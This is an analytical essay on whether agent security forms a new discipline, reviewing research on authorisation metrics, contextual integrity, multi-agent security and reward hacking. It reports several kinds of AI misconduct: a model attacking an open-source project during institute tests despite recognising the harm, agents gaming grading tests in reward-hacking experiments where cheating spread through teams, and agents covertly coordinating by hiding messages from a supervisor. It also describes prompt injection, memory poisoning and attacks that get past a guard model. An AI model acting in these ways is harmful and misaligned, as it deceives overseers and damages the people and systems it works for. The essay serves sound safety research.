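When agents attacked an open-source project during AISI's tests in July 2026, the institute's security team stopped the runs. Researchers later replayed the attack to find out why the model had done it. The response took computer security to stop the runs and alignment research to explain the attack. Agent security has problems that need both fields, but so far it has few methods of its own and no agreed standard of evidence.

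Nobody officially decides what counts as a discipline. Four tests help to distinguish a new field from a new topic in an old one:

- **Problems:** are there problems that no existing field already owns?
- **Methods:** are there techniques that specialists from neighbouring fields would have to learn?
- **Evidence:** is there a distinct standard for deciding whether a defence works?
- **Institutions:** are there standards, conferences and organisations devoted to it?

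New security mechanisms don't necessarily create a new discipline, as phone security shows. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the AI company Perplexity's response to NIST, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that desktop computers trusted the programs their owners installed and mainly guarded them against malicious data. Phones had to run apps from unknown developers, so engineers isolated each app and made it ask for permissions. Phone security still remained a branch of computer security, because engineers asked the same questions about who may do what and answered them in the same ways.

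### A branch of computer security

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls agent security "an instance of computer security". Engineers have spent decades building secure systems from parts they don't trust, and a language model is another such part. Explicit policies, unlike training, also let investigators identify the rule behind a monitor's refusal and let analysts check the monitor against a specification instead of only trying known attacks on it.

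Some failures of agents don't involve the model, so no advance in alignment would prevent them. Li and colleagues cite a flaw in OpenClaw that let an attacker run commands on a user's machine after a single click, without the language model making any decision.

But existing security mechanisms rely on assumptions about how people behave. According to Li and colleagues, desktop systems give users enough access to do serious damage because most users mean well, the risk of getting caught deters many others, and people act slowly. Browsers isolate websites from one another but leave some decisions about moving between them to the user. Agents act much faster and make many of those decisions themselves. Li and colleagues conclude that agents need new security mechanisms, although they would keep isolation and adapt least privilege. Phones also needed new mechanisms, so this need alone doesn't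 justify a new field.

A better argument comes from the problems that Christodorescu and colleagues leave open. One is how to stop security labels from spreading to everything a language model writes. They suggest three ways to find out which inputs actually influenced an output:

- estimate how much each output reveals about each input, instead of attaching an all-or-nothing label;
- remove or change an input and measure how the model's actions change;
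- trace the computation inside the model.

Suppose developers run Nadia's assistant 100 times with a stranger's email in its context and 100 times without it. If the assistant forwards the customer's thread in 60 runs with the email and in one run without it, the email is almost certainly the cause. Alignment researchers also use statistical experiments of this kind to study models' behaviour. Security and alignment researchers are also both interested in tracing the computation inside a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that developers already use such tracing to supplement alignment tests.

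Estimates like these don't meet the usual standard of evidence in information flow control. An email that changed the outcome in one run out of a thousand would probably go unnoticed in the experiment, and an attacker could send it to thousands of people. There is a good case for treating the problem as part of computer security, but solving it requires methods from machine learning, and security researchers have not yet agreed on how much certainty to require from those methods.

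### A new theory of authorisation

Wei and Xiong also place agents in the tradition of computer security, but think it lacks a theory for programs that choose their own requests. They mapped 55 recent systems onto five things such a theory should govern: the authority granted for a task, the agent's choice of plan, delegation to other agents, the flow of data, and the record of the agents' past actions. No system covered all five. Many generated policies, but almost none tracked budgets, retries and withdrawn permissions across several services.

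Wei and Xiong propose their own standard of evidence as well. Benchmarks usually record whether an agent finished its task and whether an attack succeeded. An agent can do well on both while holding far more authority than it needs. Let *C* be the set of effects that the user permitted, *E* the effects that occurred, and *M* the effects that the least demanding adequate plan would need. Two of their six measures are

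footprint = |*E* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

over-grant = |*C* \ *M*| / |*C* ∪ *M*|.

Suppose Nadia permits ten effects, her assistant uses four, and the least demanding plan would have needed only three of the ten. The footprint is then 4/10 and the over-grant is 7/10. By both measures she granted too much, even if nothing went wrong. The other four measures are effects outside the grant, duplicate actions after a retry, approval prompts per completed task, and the time before a withdrawn permission stops working.

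The theory also ranks effects by whether anyone can undo them. An agent could read files and make reversible changes under a standing permission, but it would need fresh human approval to disclose information or make a payment. That is a sensible rule for deciding when to interrupt Nadia, and the monitor can apply it without determining the reason for the agent's action.

Wei and Xiong make the most complete attempt to give agent security its own methods and evidence, but they have not tested their measures at scale. They describe their model as a conservative extension of access control. If a plan has only one step and the available operations are fixed, the model reduces to the classic check of whether a user may perform an operation on a file. Their work therefore supports extending access control more than it supports creating a new discipline.

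Wei and Xiong's claim that authorisation rather than alignment should govern agents is harder to defend. The assistant could use exactly the permissions it needs but leave the customer's most serious complaint out of its summary, and none of the six measures would change. Wei and Xiong concede in their conclusion that authorisation doesn't make behaviour competent or benign, and that "alignment keeps that half of the contract".

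### Judging whether an action fits its context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian place much of security in that other half. An attacker can misdescribe a flow of information, make different norms seem to apply, or mix a legitimate flow with a forbidden one. Detecting this requires judging whether the action fits its context, so they call for alignment methods based on contextual integrity.

This view is persuasive for an assistant like Nadia's, because nobody could list in advance every norm that governs an office's email, such as which colleagues should hear about a complaint. A model that understands the norms can handle cases that no rule covers.

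But a model that understands a norm may not follow it. When researchers asked, Claude Mythos 5 usually recognised that its attack on the open-source project was harmful, and it attacked anyway. An attacker can also target the model's judgement. Adding a second model as a guard may not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which combining separately developed attacks on the model and the guard got past both.

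Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own theorem also limits what alignment can do, because it applies even to a perfectly aligned model. That model still needs good evidence, such as a reliable directory of addresses, which someone has to build and protect from tampering. Agent security depends on alignment for decisions that no rule anticipates, but that doesn't make it part of alignment, because the directory, the monitor and the credentials still need ordinary security engineering.

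### Identity, task, trajectory and memory

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, attributes much of the confusion to poor definitions. Its conference abstract, *Position*, gives the example of a command to delete user data, which could be part of resetting a test environment or the result of a prompt injection attacking a live system. The paper therefore proposes to define agent security by four components:

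- identity, or who has authority and how the agent authenticates them;
- task, or which objectives they have authorised;
- trajectory, or how the agent's actions and observations unfold;
- memory, or which stored information the agent may retrieve.

Under this definition, prompt injection is a violation of identity, because the agent gives a stranger's words authority that the stranger doesn't have. The definition also takes time into account. Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT first saved a memory and later stole conversations, so checking each step separately could miss the connection.

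According to the framework, few existing defences deal specifically with memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful content in an agent's memory. The paper reports that current systems do not track where a memory came from well enough to tell a stored record from an authenticated command.

It also suggests a useful experiment, in which testers hold the action constant and change the task. Nadia's assistant should delete a folder of old drafts when she asks it to clear them out, but not when she asks for a summary. An agent that deletes the folder in both cases is ignoring the task, while one that refuses in both cases has probably just learned that deletion is dangerous. The second agent would get a perfect score on a test made up only of attacks.

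The four components are less new than the experiment. Computer security already has authentication, authorisation, policies that depend on earlier events, and access control for stored data. Identity also doesn't explain every injection. In the refund example, a genuine customer could send the email and lie about having approval, so the agent could identify everyone correctly and still act on a false claim. The framework is more convincing as a checklist. An auditor could ask Nadia's employer who may instruct the assistant, how it verifies them, and what happens when a stored memory contains an instruction.

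### Agents that influence one another

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues for a separate field of multi-agent security, on the grounds that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. For example, two agents might coordinate to deceive a user by hiding messages in ordinary-looking posts on a shared message board, and a supervisor could read every post without noticing. The paper traces the field's start to a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

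Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that every existing field covers only part of the problem. Cryptographers know how parties that don't trust one another can compute something together, but their methods don't cover agents talking freely in ordinary language. Game theorists study strategic opponents, while AI safety researchers have concentrated on single agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want to combine this work before the threats become common.

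Some of the problems in agent security are older than language models. Lampson described hidden channels between programs in 1973, and Wei and Xiong note that researchers showed in 2011 how one Android app could get another to use its permissions on the first app's behalf. Language-model agents add a new problem because they can invent a code or a plan that no programmer wrote. OpenAI's agents did this when they began leaving messages in folder names.

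*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some of the best experimental evidence that a group can behave differently from its members. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and studied reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they could not complete as specified. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

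In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions. The table combines results from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No team or record | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
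| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The cheat spread partly because it showed agents how to pass the test, but agents also seem to have taken its acceptance as permission. When agents working alone received one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had no cheat to copy. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated.

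Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the recent code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments with labels, because Vaid chose where to plant the first cheater but not which other agents would cheat.

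The habit of cheating did not always last. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These results are a strong argument for testing agents in groups. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have seen a 7% cheating rate and had little reason to expect 94%. The results are a weaker argument for a separate discipline, because the spread depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. A team of such agents would presumably not have spread the cheat, so better alignment of each member could have protected the group.

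One good result doesn't show that alignment will always be enough. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model on one kind of task, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An earlier study by Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A company that mixes models, or replaces one with another, would have to test the new combination.

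The experiments also involved no attacker and no forbidden tool call. Every agent had permission to submit code, so a monitor checking permissions would have allowed every cheat. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and letting honest agents warn the team before that point. The paper provides some of the best evidence for multi-agent security, yet it ends by encouraging researchers in another field, alignment, to study groups of agents.

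Schroeder de Witt and colleagues define their field very broadly. It includes any person or process that can affect a group of agents or that the agents can affect, so even a phishing attack on one of the agents' developers falls within it. A company protecting a system does need to consider all of this, but a field defined this way would overlap with most of computer security. A narrower field devoted to failures that appear only when agents interact would be easier to justify.

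### Where institutions place agent security

Standards bodies have started work devoted to agents, but most do it within existing fields. NIST's 2026 request for information, quoted in Li and colleagues' response, asked which threats are unique to agents compared with traditional software, and which are unique to groups of agents compared with single ones. It did not announce a new field. NIST's cybersecurity centre has also started a project on agent identity. According to Wei and Xiong, the project's concept paper covers identification, authorisation, delegation and logging, all familiar subjects in computer security.

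OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The agent report that accompanies the Singapore Consensus used this list as one source for its own list of hazards, along with Chinese standards research and guidance from national cybersecurity agencies.

The Consensus places agent security within AI safety. Casper and Mindermann put defences against prompt injection under adversarial robustness and attacks on groups of agents under verification, and they give the design of safer agents its own section. The accompanying report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It starts with least privilege, followed by traceable identity and auditability, all of which come from computer security. Another principle, legibility, includes monitoring a model's written reasoning, a technique from alignment research. The report finds that the principles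 vary widely in maturity, with work on groups of agents among the least settled.

Industry also mixes the fields. The Frontier Model Forum lists misaligned actions among the chief security challenges for agents. It calls for standard tests of how reliably agents handle sensitive tasks when nobody is attacking them, and such tests would count as safety research under many definitions.

An organisation's name doesn't reliably show which field it works in. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but the institute still studies alignment, as its work on Mythos 5 shows. "AI security" can also mean protecting a company's models from theft or using AI to find flaws in other software, so a new name would not by itself bring more attention to agents.

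### The costs of separation and merger

A separate discipline could make someone responsible for problems that existing teams can each regard as somebody else's job, such as tracking a shared budget across services or recording where an agent's memories came from. It could also train people who understand both reference monitors and model behaviour.

But adding another team would create another handoff where warnings could get lost. OpenAI missed warnings this way when it labeled Rehberger's first report about ChatGPT's memory a safety issue and closed it, and again in June 2026, when its incident managers didn't see why communication between agents mattered. A separate agent security team would help only if the other teams knew when to involve it.

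Separation also encourages people to duplicate work under different names, and two papers from 2026 use the same name, "action alignment", for different things. Li and Zhao's definition covers competence, restraint and resistance to attackers, while *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* uses the term for a narrower property and treats the source of an instruction separately. A developer who claims that an agent has action alignment would have to say which paper's definition they mean.

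A more serious danger is that a field built around permissions would develop measures that miss harm done through permitted actions. If Vaid's agents had worked under Wei and Xiong's rules, with submitting code as a permitted effect, the count of effects outside the grant would have been zero even when 94% of the agents cheated. Managers could reasonably have concluded that the system was secure and might have stopped looking for problems.

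Merging the fields is also risky, because one kind of evidence could displace the other. If alignment researchers judged security by average behaviour, the 0.5% success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 would look excellent, even though attackers succeeded in 35% of the scenarios in the same competition.

Security engineers who judged alignment by the number of blocked attacks would have little reason to ask why a model behaved well. They would miss that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero in AISI's simulations for different reasons.

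An organisation can have one team investigate all incidents but report two results, one for security and one for alignment. This avoids some of the problems of separating the two fields, which come mostly from dividing people, and some of the problems of merging them, which come mostly from combining measurements. For Nadia's assistant, the team would report whether a determined attacker could cause any forbidden action, and how often the permitted actions went against what she wanted.
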